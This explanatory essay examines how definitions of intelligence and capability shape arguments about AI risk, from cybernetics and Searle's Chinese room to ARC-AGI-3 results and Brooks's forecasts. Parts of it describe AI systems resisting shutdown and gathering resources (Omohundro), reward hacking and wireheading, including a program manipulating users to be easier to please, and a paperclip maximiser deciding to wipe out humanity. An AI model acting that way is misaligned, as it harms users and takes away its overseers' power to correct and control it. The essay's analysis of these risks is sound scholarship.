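# Capability and human-like intelligence in the assessment of AI risk

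## Intelligence, capability and goals: what the words mean

Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on what "intelligence" means. Some people doubt that AI is dangerous because they think it is not really intelligent, since it does not understand or want anything. Their opponents reply that a machine can do great harm without understanding or wanting anything in the human sense. Part of this disagreement is about facts, such as what present systems can do and where their goals come from. The rest arises because people use the same words to mean different things.

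A heat-seeking missile senses the heat of an aircraft's engine, turns towards it, corrects its course when the aircraft turns, and explodes when it is close enough. It does not understand what an aircraft is, or that there is a person inside. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* argues that the missile still has a goal in a narrow sense, because a goal of hitting the target is the most economical explanation of its behaviour. The article adds that a threatened person has reason to fear goals of this kind, whether or not the machine is conscious.

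A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that people designed the missile, chose its target and launched it, so it is dangerous in the way a landmine is, and the sensible thing to fear is whoever owns it. The example shows that a machine can steer and kill without a mind. Most of the argument, however, is about a separate question, whether a machine could become a danger that nobody intended.

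### Purpose as feedback

The claim that a machine can have a purpose is older than the term "artificial intelligence". During the Second World War the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one. He and Bigelow wrote a short essay on the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, and it became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

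In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow considered only an object's input and output, not what is inside it. Input is any outside event that changes the object, and output is any change the object makes in its surroundings. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event.

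They called only some machines "intrinsically purposeful", such as a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. A roulette wheel does not qualify, because it is designed to move without purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement, though orderly, does not head for any final condition. A gun can be fired at random as easily as at a target, so reaching a goal is not part of how it works.

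The torpedo stands apart because it uses negative feedback, in which the error between an object and its goal controls what the object does next. A sensor measures the present state, and the machine compares the measurement with the goal to find the error. The machine then acts to reduce the error and measures again, repeating this until the error is gone or something stops it. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when it reads 18 and off when it reads 20. A torpedo that picks up more noise on its left side than on its right steers left until the two sides match. Engineers had relied on feedback since the steam-engine governors of the nineteenth century, as Pickering notes, but applying one analysis to machines, animals and people was new.

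Rosenblueth and colleagues supported that step by comparing how feedback fails in machines and in people. Suppose a machine follows a moving light and turns too far. It then receives a stronger signal from the other side, turns too far back, and swings more and more widely until it misses the light altogether. Patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, have a very similar problem. When asked to lift a glass of water to the mouth, they swing the hand more and more widely and spill the water. The essay also classifies feedback by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba merely follows whatever it reacts to, while a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting the paths of both the target and the stone. Rosenblueth and colleagues described these large differences without needing to mention understanding.

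Their definition of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal makes purpose depend partly on the observer, a weakness they admitted. They were also slightly inconsistent about feedback, writing that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it but then allowing for purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike, which is too quick to correct. Feedback is still the more useful half of their account, because anyone can check for it by moving the target and watching whether the machine follows. A system is *goal-directed*, in this sense, when it changes its actions with circumstances so as to keep moving towards some outcome.

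### A goal, sensors and effectors

The same idea applies to software. *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?* (Eshelman and Derrick, 2015), an article in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, defines a goal-driven agent as an autonomous agent or system with one or more goals and suitable sensors and effectors. Sensors are the hardware or software through which it receives input from its environment, and effectors are the means by which it acts on that environment. *Autonomous* here means operating without a person directing or approving each action. A torpedo has a hydrophone as a sensor, and a rudder, a propeller and a warhead as effectors. A computer program may use one network connection as both.

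Eshelman and Derrick's main examples are computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine: ILOVEYOU in 2000, Code Red in 2001 and MyDoom in 2004. ILOVEYOU mailed itself to everyone in the victim's address book. Code Red tried internet addresses at random, looking for web servers with a particular flaw. None of these programs had any hostility or politics in it. Eshelman and Derrick conclude that simple goals, "as assigned by humans", were enough to affect economies and defence departments around the world.

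Heartbleed, discovered in 2014, does not belong on their list. They themselves call it a bug, and it was a mistake in widely used encryption software that let attackers read data they should not have seen. It had no goal and did nothing by itself. The point about worms stands without it, but has the same limit as the missile example, because people wrote the worms and chose what they would do. Unlike the missile, though, the worms kept spreading to new victims after their release, with nobody steering them.

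An *objective* is the outcome or score that people build or train a system to achieve. A system may score well on its objective in ways that its designers did not want, which researchers call *reward hacking*. An *instrumental goal* is something that a system pursues only because it helps with another goal, such as gaining money or computing power. Eshelman and Derrick draw on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's prediction that goal-driven systems will tend to acquire resources and resist being turned off, even if nobody programmed them to. If that is right, it weakens the sceptic's reply about the missile, because a machine would have some goals that people did not give it.

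### The human bundle and success at goals

A torpedo can be purposeful in the 1943 sense without anyone calling it intelligent. In everyday speech, "intelligent" covers understanding, consciousness, real beliefs and desires, and general good sense. *Human-like intelligence* is a fair name for this combination. In people these parts come together, so there is seldom a reason to separate them, but with animals there already is. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of a pet dog. A person who asks whether the dog is conscious may want to know whether it really understands things or only runs through complicated instincts, whether it is aware of itself, or whether it has experiences. The answers could differ, and for machines they could differ more. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology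 Of Conscious AI*, argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. If he is right, a computer program could become extremely able and still experience nothing.

The other meaning of "intelligence" concerns results. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs (2017) sort definitions of AI by whether they concern thought or behaviour, and by whether they measure it against human beings or an ideal of rationality. For political and military purposes they choose rational behaviour, because what matters there is what a system manages to do in the world. The two meanings are easy to confuse, even in a survey as careful as theirs. They describe "strong AI" in the main text as a machine that matches the full range of human performance, but in a footnote as a machine with consciousness, sentience and mind.

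The word *capability* avoids this trouble. It means what a system can achieve when someone gives it a task, however it does so. *General capability* is capability across many kinds of task, including tasks nobody built it for.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to make the second meaning exact. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they drew on a large collection of existing definitions to describe intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expressed that description mathematically.

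In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, a good player will notice after a while and change the guess. Chess and almost any other problem fit the same scheme.

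The formula for the intelligence of an agent is a sum over environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have the following meanings.

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, in view of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
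- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total can never exceed 1.
- E is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity cuts the weight in half.
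- Σ (sigma) means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights largely determine an agent's score. An environment that needs 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about 1/1,000,000. An agent that earns 0.1 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one therefore scores more than a hundred times as high as an agent that earns 0.9 in the complex one and nothing in the simple one. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low because it was superb in one rather complex environment and useless in all the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations and usually repeats the best one.

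Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Legg and Hutter say they offer a definition, not a test. The weights are also open to dispute. They rest on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that appeal as a reason for defining intelligence this way. A plainer problem for assessing danger is that an average over all possible environments can hide great ability in the one environment where people get hurt. A homing torpedo, for example, would have a universal intelligence close to zero, even though it can sink ships.

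Consciousness does not appear in the formula. Legg and Hutter are not persuaded by the philosopher John Searle's objection that a system might behave intelligently and understand nothing. They argue that if understanding measurably affects performance, Υ already reflects it, and that otherwise there is no practical reason to care about it.

### Chollet's alternative

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought that definitions based on performance were incomplete. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks, taking account of its priors (what it had built in at the start), its experience (how much practice it has had) and the difficulty of generalising from that practice to new situations. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks they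 have not met before, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

Chollet's reason is that developers can "buy" skill at almost any fixed task by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data. We can then infer little from that skill about how the system would cope with a new task. His standard example is chess. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that would also help with many other tasks. A chess program may have no such abilities, and Chollet would credit the intelligence to the programmers who wrote it.

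The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table prepared beforehand. Legg and Hutter accept that, on their view, such a table would be intelligent if it did well across a wide range of environments, however absurd its workings. By Chollet's standard it would have next to no intelligence, because its makers put all the skill in beforehand and it acquires none. Chollet also rejects a single scale for every possible mind. He wants to measure machines on the tasks that matter to people and against human performance. He uses "human-like" intelligence to mean that range of tasks, not consciousness.

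Chollet offers his definition of intelligence as a guide for research, not as the only correct one, and it has clear advantages for that purpose. He separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces, which is a frozen set of abilities for one task. A guidance program that engineers train once and then install in a missile is a skill program. It may have no intelligence by his definition, but the harm it does comes from its skill. Efficient learning also matters to risk, because it helps a system deal with defences and surprises that nobody prepared it for.

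Chollet built a test on his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Its third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. AI systems now do very well on it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning from one step to the next. It also reported that the model needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The 96% figure warrants some caution because Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that the foundation revised five of its metrics after launch.

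The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% shows how much a score can depend on the set-up around a model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, yet it did badly at these two-dimensional puzzles until engineers let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Capability therefore belongs to a whole system, including its memory and tools, and a low score may reflect the set-up more than the model.

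Such results might not persuade someone who says that machines are not really intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Someone who uses "intelligence" to mean understanding or consciousness can say that even a score of 99.9% measures something else.

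### Four systems compared

The distinctions are easier to see in particular machines. The last row of the table describes a *language-model agent*. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more text, and an agent is a language model with tools and the freedom to carry out tasks over many steps.

| System | Sensing | Acting | Adapting | Objective | Generality | Understanding (disputed) |
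|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Temperature of a room | Turns heating on or off | Follows the reading; learns nothing | A set temperature | None | Almost nobody claims it |
| Homing torpedo | Signals from a target | Steers and explodes | Changes course when the target moves | Reaching the target | None | Almost nobody claims it |
| Chess program | Position on the board | Makes moves | Answers any legal move; fails if the rules change | Winning the game | One game | Few claim it |
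| Language-model agent | Text, images, results from its tools | Writes, runs code, operates other software | Revises its plan as results come in; can work out unfamiliar games | The user's task, on top of what training rewarded | Wide | Serious disagreement |

The chess program solves much harder problems than the torpedo does, but it is harmless because all it can do is move a piece. The torpedo is dangerous because it carries an explosive. De Spiegeleire and colleagues class both Deep Blue and the guidance systems of anti-missile cannons as "narrow" AI, meaning machines that equal or surpass people at specific tasks. This is a reasonable description of ability, but as a guide to danger it leaves out *access*: the tools, permissions, machinery or weapons through which a system can affect the world.

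Access matters even more for the language-model agent, because its effectors are whatever its users connect it to. The same model can be a writing aid on one computer and the operator of a company's network on another. The agent also differs from the torpedo in *propensity*, which is how readily a system uses a capability in a given way when it has the chance. An agent that can write a computer worm may refuse to do so, or may refuse one user and comply with another. A *threat model* combines these factors in a step-by-step account of how harm could come about. For the worm, it would cover who or what sets the task, whether the agent can find a flaw to exploit, whether it can reach the network, and what might stop it.

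The definitions of two more terms are less settled. An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A torpedo aimed at a particular ship is a doubtful case, because the crew selected the target. *Agency* is the capacity to act on the world towards goals. By this minimal definition, even a thermostat has a little agency. Many philosophers require more, such as beliefs, reasons or a point of view, and they disagree about how much more.

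Four views of the danger give these terms different weight. The first is that a machine without a mind is no threat by itself, and that any danger comes from the people who build and use it. The second is that what a system can do is enough to make it dangerous, whatever goes on inside it. The third is that intelligence of either kind gets too much attention, and that harm depends mainly on the power and access people give machines. The fourth treats agency and intelligence as separate, so a system might have a lot of one and very little of the other.

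## The view that a machine without a mind is no threat of its own

People who hold this view accept that machines can do harm, but they think a machine has no will, so any harm it does starts with a person who built it, aimed it or failed to check it. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, gave an early and unusually clear statement of the view in a 1960 reply to Norbert Wiener in the journal *Science*.

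### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Wiener had helped to define purpose as feedback in 1943, and by the end of the 1950s he was worried about machines that learn. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore step in at any time and change what it is doing.

Wiener's example was checkers. The simplest program scores each possible move with a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, using fixed weights, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also records its games. It occasionally stops to work out which weights best fit the games it won as opposed to the ones it lost, then uses those weights in later games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs were clearly better than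 the people who had programmed them. Although a person had chosen the factors, nobody had chosen the final weights or foreseen the tactics they produced.

Wiener also worried about speed. He allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but this is no use if they understand it only after the machine has finished. Even a person with a working off switch has to know when to use it. For example, the owner of a bottle factory that automatically produces as much as it can may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

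His gravest case was a machine that decides when to press the button in a "push-button war". Nobody could train it on real wars of that kind, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but leads to the nation's destruction.

Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, disagreed. In his reply, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", and that nothing comes out of it that was not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer also wrote. He added that to think otherwise is to believe either in magic or that human will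 is an illusion.

The two men hardly disagreed about how the program worked. Samuel had put in the factors and the rule for adjusting the weights, so in one sense the winning strategy came from him. But he could not have written it down beforehand, and the program could beat him with it. Wiener had asked whether people can foresee what a machine will do and stop it in time, but Samuel's reply is about whose will the machine carries out. Wiener's war machine has no will of its own either, and the country is lost even though the machine does what its programmers told it to do.

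Samuel kept his view as computers improved. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". By 1981 he expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them, but he still objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings" (Samuel, 1981). He was commenting on a paper from about 1952 in which Wiener had described the danger of machines as merely "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought this was still right, and that Wiener had later become almost paranoid.

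Later writers reached Samuel's conclusion for three reasons that are easily confused. Some say that a computer has no mind and therefore no motives. This is a philosophical claim, and no test of performance can refute it. Others say that a machine has no drive to survive or dominate, whether or not it has a mind. This is a claim about where goals come from, and people can check it by watching what machines do. Still others say that machines are not capable enough to threaten anybody, a claim that can be tested again with every new system.

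### No mind: Searle's argument

The philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) gave the "no mind" claim its most exact form. In 2014 he reviewed *Superintelligence*, a book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. Searle's reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer, simply as a computer, manipulates symbols according to rules.
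2. Manipulating symbols does not by itself produce consciousness.
3. Real motivation, meaning beliefs and desires of the system's own, requires consciousness.
4. Therefore a computer cannot set out by itself, from its own motives, to destroy us.

Searle went further than he needed to by arguing that a machine's computation depends on an observer. In a passage quoted in New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017), he argued that when a person adds 2 and 2, the adding is real whatever anyone else thinks. A pocket calculator only undergoes electrical changes, which count as addition because a conscious person interprets them that way. This does not make any machine safer, because Searle also held that the electrical changes themselves do not depend on an observer. A current that releases a bomb will do so whether or not anyone interprets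 it as a calculation.

Searle supported the second premise with the Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes in detail. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols by their shapes and passes out other symbols according to the rules. His answers are so good that the people outside think he speaks Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word of it. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that the man lacks, so running the program cannot give it understanding.

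The most common reply is that the man is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system but still not know which symbol meant "hamburger". Some critics say that running the program might create a second mind, separate from the man's. If someone asked the room in Chinese how tall it was or what it had eaten for breakfast, the answers would not be true of Searle, so his failure to understand them may not show that nobody does. Others accept his verdict on the room but think that a computer could attach meanings to its symbols if it had a robot body, with cameras to see hamburgers and arms to pick them up. Philosophers have argued about this for more than forty years without settling it.

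The argument that a machine without a mind is no threat of its own has a gap whether or not Searle is right about understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his 1980 argument concerned understanding and does not directly support his later step to consciousness. A person could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might have the desires of a dog and no language. In the thought experiment, Searle also assumes that the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. If the slips of paper were orders to a missile crew, the crew would fire. His argument therefore puts no limit on what a computer can do.

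Searle's conclusion applies to machines that only compute, and he did not claim that only living things could have minds. He pointed out that a computer model of a heart pumps no blood, but an artificial heart does, because it duplicates what a real heart does instead of simulating it. An artificial brain would have to duplicate whatever causes consciousness in real brains, and he left open whether some other material could do so.

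The third premise matters most for safety. Searle agreed that behaviour is often enough. If a computer can fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess, its lack of consciousness does not matter. He made an exception for a superintelligence with malicious motives, because the malice would have to be real and "without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real". Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, and Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, both quote this passage and reply that the behaviour is dangerous whether or not the malice is real.

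Searle's most important concession is that a machine without a mind could still be deadly. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes him as saying that it is easy to imagine robots "programmed by a conscious mind to kill every recognizable human in sight". Such robots would be as deadly as any in Bostrom's book. Searle denied only that they would have decided to kill on their own, and he located the source of the danger in the person who writes the program.

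If Searle is right, people who worry about AI should watch its programmers, owners and commanders rather than wonder what the machine wants. The political theorist Peter Levine draws this lesson in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*. He thinks a computer has no more will to rebel than a piece of furniture, and is dangerous only when people misuse it, as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. These examples fit his claim poorly, since fires and reactors have also killed people when nobody meant any harm.

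Searle considered a machine that a person programs to kill and a machine that decides to kill from its own desires. He left out a machine whose makers wanted something else, and which kills people while doing what they built it to do. Wiener's war machine is of this kind. It needs no consciousness or malice, and no malicious programmer. The programmers may well be to blame, as a defender of Searle can still say, but blaming them afterwards does not prevent the deaths, and advice to watch out for people with bad intentions would not have helped.

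Two months after Searle's death, Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025) used his Chinese room argument and his account of intentionality, the way a thought is about something, to separate AI computation from human thought. Anil Seth's argument linking consciousness to life also supports the "no mind" claim. Neither argument needs revising when a better model comes out, so the claim cannot be used to judge whether that model is more dangerous than the last one.

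### No drives: Pinker, Zador and LeCun

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts the danger because he distinguishes intelligence from motivation, an argument that has little to do with consciousness. In a passage that MIRI reproduces, he defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He thinks people who imagine robots deposing their masters are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto them. He attributes the urges of despots and murderers to natural selection in one species of primate, and argues that an artificial intelligence could just as easily develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

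The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun gave a fuller version of this view in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They argue that intelligence supplies the means to reach a goal but not the goal itself. Natural selection built goals such as survival into animals' nervous systems. AI systems have not gone through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct and no urge to dominate that might come from one. Their intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it".

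Zador and LeCun support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though competing males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that the wish to dominate goes with testosterone more than with intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the most intelligent.

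This argument differs from Searle's, though he could have accepted all of it. Zador and LeCun argue that even a *sentient* AI would not want to take over the world. Their argument does not depend on machines being weak either. They can imagine a third world war between armies of superintelligent robots, but they write that the robots would remain under human command and "we will have only ourselves to blame". They call the use of AI in weapons almost certain and consider it a more serious worry than an accidental takeover.

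The elephants are good evidence that intelligence alone does not produce a wish to dominate, since males and females of the same species presumably do not differ much in intelligence yet behave very differently. But the elephants do not show that only natural selection can produce such a wish. Training a machine is also a kind of selection, because it keeps the changes that raise a score, and language models learn from the writings of humans, who have many drives. A machine with no survival instinct might also resist being turned off because it cannot finish its task once it is off, which is roughly MIRI's answer to Pinker. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems behave this way.

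Zador and LeCun also make setting a machine's goals sound easier than it is. They mention Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Many of Asimov's stories are about such laws going wrong. Wiener warned of the same difficulty in 1960, when he wrote that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a fast machine is the one they want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

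### Not capable enough: Brooks, Landgrebe and Smith

In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Rodney Brooks, a founder of the robot company iRobot, told readers to relax because malevolent AI was not worth worrying about for the next few hundred years. He argued that a malevolent machine would need an intention to harm people, a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools that could outmanoeuvre human ones, and enough insight into people to outwit them. He expected each of these to be very hard to build and thought that achieving all of them would take, "most likely, centuries".

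He illustrated the distance with the Roomba, iRobot's vacuum cleaner, which he thought had perhaps more volition than any other robot of the time. It comes out on schedule, finds its way round rearranged furniture, avoids falling down stairs, and circles over a dirty patch until the sound of dirt in the air flow dies down. But it does not know that people exist, and it treats a person in its path like any other obstacle.

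Brooks meant this to be reassuring, and it is reassuring about a vacuum cleaner. But a heavy, fast machine that could not tell a person from any other obstacle would be dangerous for that very reason. Understanding people would help a machine outwit them, but it could run them over without that understanding. Brooks treated malevolence as the test of whether a machine is a threat, though malevolence takes far more ability than many ordinary ways of causing harm.

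Brooks's timescale also had weak support. He cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 predictions about human-level AI as evidence that nobody knows when it will come, but then said confidently that it was centuries away. Sotala replied that the study gave reason to doubt confident predictions in either direction. Brooks had also written that deep learning does little to help a machine know that cats and dogs are more like each other than like salamanders. A language model can now explain this at length, whether or not it can be said to know it.

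Brooks has since separated the question of whether machines have minds from the question of whether they need containing, at least in practice. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) admits that he did not foresee language models in particular. He predicts that over the coming decade people will surround them with mechanisms "to keep them boxed in", and says that for most applications nobody has invented these yet. Language models are still tools in his sense, but ones that need containing. His view about minds has not changed. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a post from the summer, Brooks (2026) keeps his forecast that before 2050 no robot will have any real idea of its own existence, or understand that humans exist in the way a six-year-old does. He expects no robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog before 2048.

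The January scorecard also describes a small accident that fits Wiener's warning better than it fits any story about malevolence. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis could treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes sent a request for a human operator to confirm that it was safe to go. The taxis passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests came faster than staff could answer, and waiting taxis blocked the junctions. Waymo then announced an update that would let the cars proceed "more decisively", which Brooks interprets as removing a safety check because there were not enough people to operate it.

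Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a much stronger claim about capability. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), now in its second edition, they argue that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. According to the summary on PhilPeople, a database of philosophers' work, they reason that human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would run on a computer. When the first edition came out, Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. The new edition extends the argument to large language models.

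Even if both reasons are correct, Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion follows only if a machine must model the brain to match what the brain can do, which is doubtful. Aircraft fly without modelling the muscles of birds. GPT-5.6 Sol solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, though nobody built it as a model of a mathematician's nervous system. Landgrebe and Smith may reply that such feats fall short of human intelligence as a whole, which includes mastery of language and social life. That reply defends their claim about human intelligence but makes it less reassuring, because a system can do great damage long before it equals a person at everything. The ILOVEYOU worm, for example, was a few pages of code and reached computers around the world.

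Anyone who gives up the claim that machines are too weak can keep the other two. Samuel expected far more of computers in 1981 than Wiener had in 1952, and still denied them a will. Zador and LeCun allowed for even superintelligent armies. But the more capable the machine, the more it matters whether the other two claims are true. A Roomba with the wrong goal leaves a dirty carpet, so it hardly matters whether Zador and LeCun are right about where its goals come from. If a system can run a company's network or direct weapons, a mistake on that point could do great harm.

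## The view that what a system can do is enough to make it dangerous

People who hold this view think one can judge whether a machine is dangerous without first deciding whether it has a mind. A machine affects people only through its behaviour, so they look at what it can do and which results it steers towards. Few of them base their case on a claim that machines understand or want anything, and some grant, at least for the sake of argument, that machines never will.

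Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, stated this view in his 2014 comment on Searle's review. Searle had written that anyone trying to build an artificial brain should attend to inner mental processes, not external behaviour. Hibbard answered that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger of AI comes from its behaviour and does not depend on consciousness. He noted that computers that drive cars and fly aeroplanes can hurt people, and that Google had put much effort into making its cars safe. He expected great danger from computers that could run the whole world economy and keep every person constant company.

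The word "backwards" is a little unfair. Searle was explaining how to make a mind, and for that purpose the inner processes matter, since a machine might imitate a brain's behaviour without having a mind. But in the same review he said that an uprising of superintelligent computers was "not a real danger", and that danger depends on how the computers behave.

Hibbard also described dangers that involve no malice. In "wireheading", a machine obtains its reward without doing the work its designers meant to encourage. It might corrupt its own observations, as a cleaning robot would if it covered its camera to avoid detecting dirt. It might also change the people whose approval it is rewarded for. A program rewarded for pleasing its users could make them easier to please. Hibbard feared that people would be careless about these dangers because they would be using the machines to compete with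 one another.

### Häggström's chess program

The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote a more detailed reply to Searle, which is useful because it grants, for the sake of argument, that the Chinese room argument succeeds and that no computer has real beliefs or desires. Häggström does not accept the argument himself. In *Can a robot be conscious?*, Häggström (2016) compares the man who has memorised the rule book to a patient with multiple personalities, and sees no reason to believe the English-speaking personality over the Chinese-speaking one.

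Häggström then separates inner experience from outward behaviour. The Chinese room argument concerns only inner experience, and Searle has admitted that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a program would need structures that function as beliefs and desires, even if it had no real ones. Häggström calls these "z-beliefs" and "z-desires", after "zombie", the philosophers' word for a being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing. A person can come to want Manchester United to win the league, or to want humanity wiped out. If Searle's admission stands, a program that duplicates the person's behaviour must be able to form the matching z-desires.

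Nobody has copied a brain in this way, so Häggström turns to existing chess programs. A chess program looks ahead along many lines of play and gives each final position a score that depends on adjustable settings. The program plays fast games against versions of itself and keeps the settings that seem to win. It may end up giving a high score to positions that combine a certain pawn structure with both rooks on the c-file, one of the board's eight columns. It then tends to move its rooks there when that pawn structure comes up, although no programmer told it to, and so has a z-desire to place them there. Knowing that this desire is not real doesn't help an opponent, because the program makes the same moves regardless.

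Häggström applies this to Bostrom's favourite example, a superintelligent machine programmed to produce as many paperclips as it can. The machine works out that people will get in its way and forms a z-desire to wipe them out. Häggström asks why this machine could not form a new z-desire without supervision if a chess program can.

Häggström's argument is compatible with all of Searle's premises, including the claim that real motives require consciousness. It is also compatible with his conclusion that a computer cannot set out to destroy us from motives of its own, if "motives" means real ones. Häggström rejects the further inference that such a computer is "not a real danger". That inference assumes that only real motives could lead a machine to do something its makers neither asked for nor foresaw, and the chess program is a counterexample. Samuel could have called the rook manoeuvre a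 "subsidiary intention" of the programmers, since they told the program to win. But by the same reasoning, wiping out humanity would be a subsidiary intention of the people who wanted paperclips, and calling it that would not protect them.

Searle had come close to granting the main point himself. In an earlier article in The New York Review of Books, he imagined a "Chess Room", a version of the Chinese room in which the man does not know chess and the symbols stand for positions and moves. If the rule book is good enough, the man wins. Searle concluded that the man understands nothing of chess, and that Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, understood nothing of it either. He called Deep Blue as irrelevant to human concerns as a steel robot that carries a football and is too strong for any human to tackle. He may be right about what such machines can teach us about the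 human mind, but the robot could still injure a player who stood in its way.

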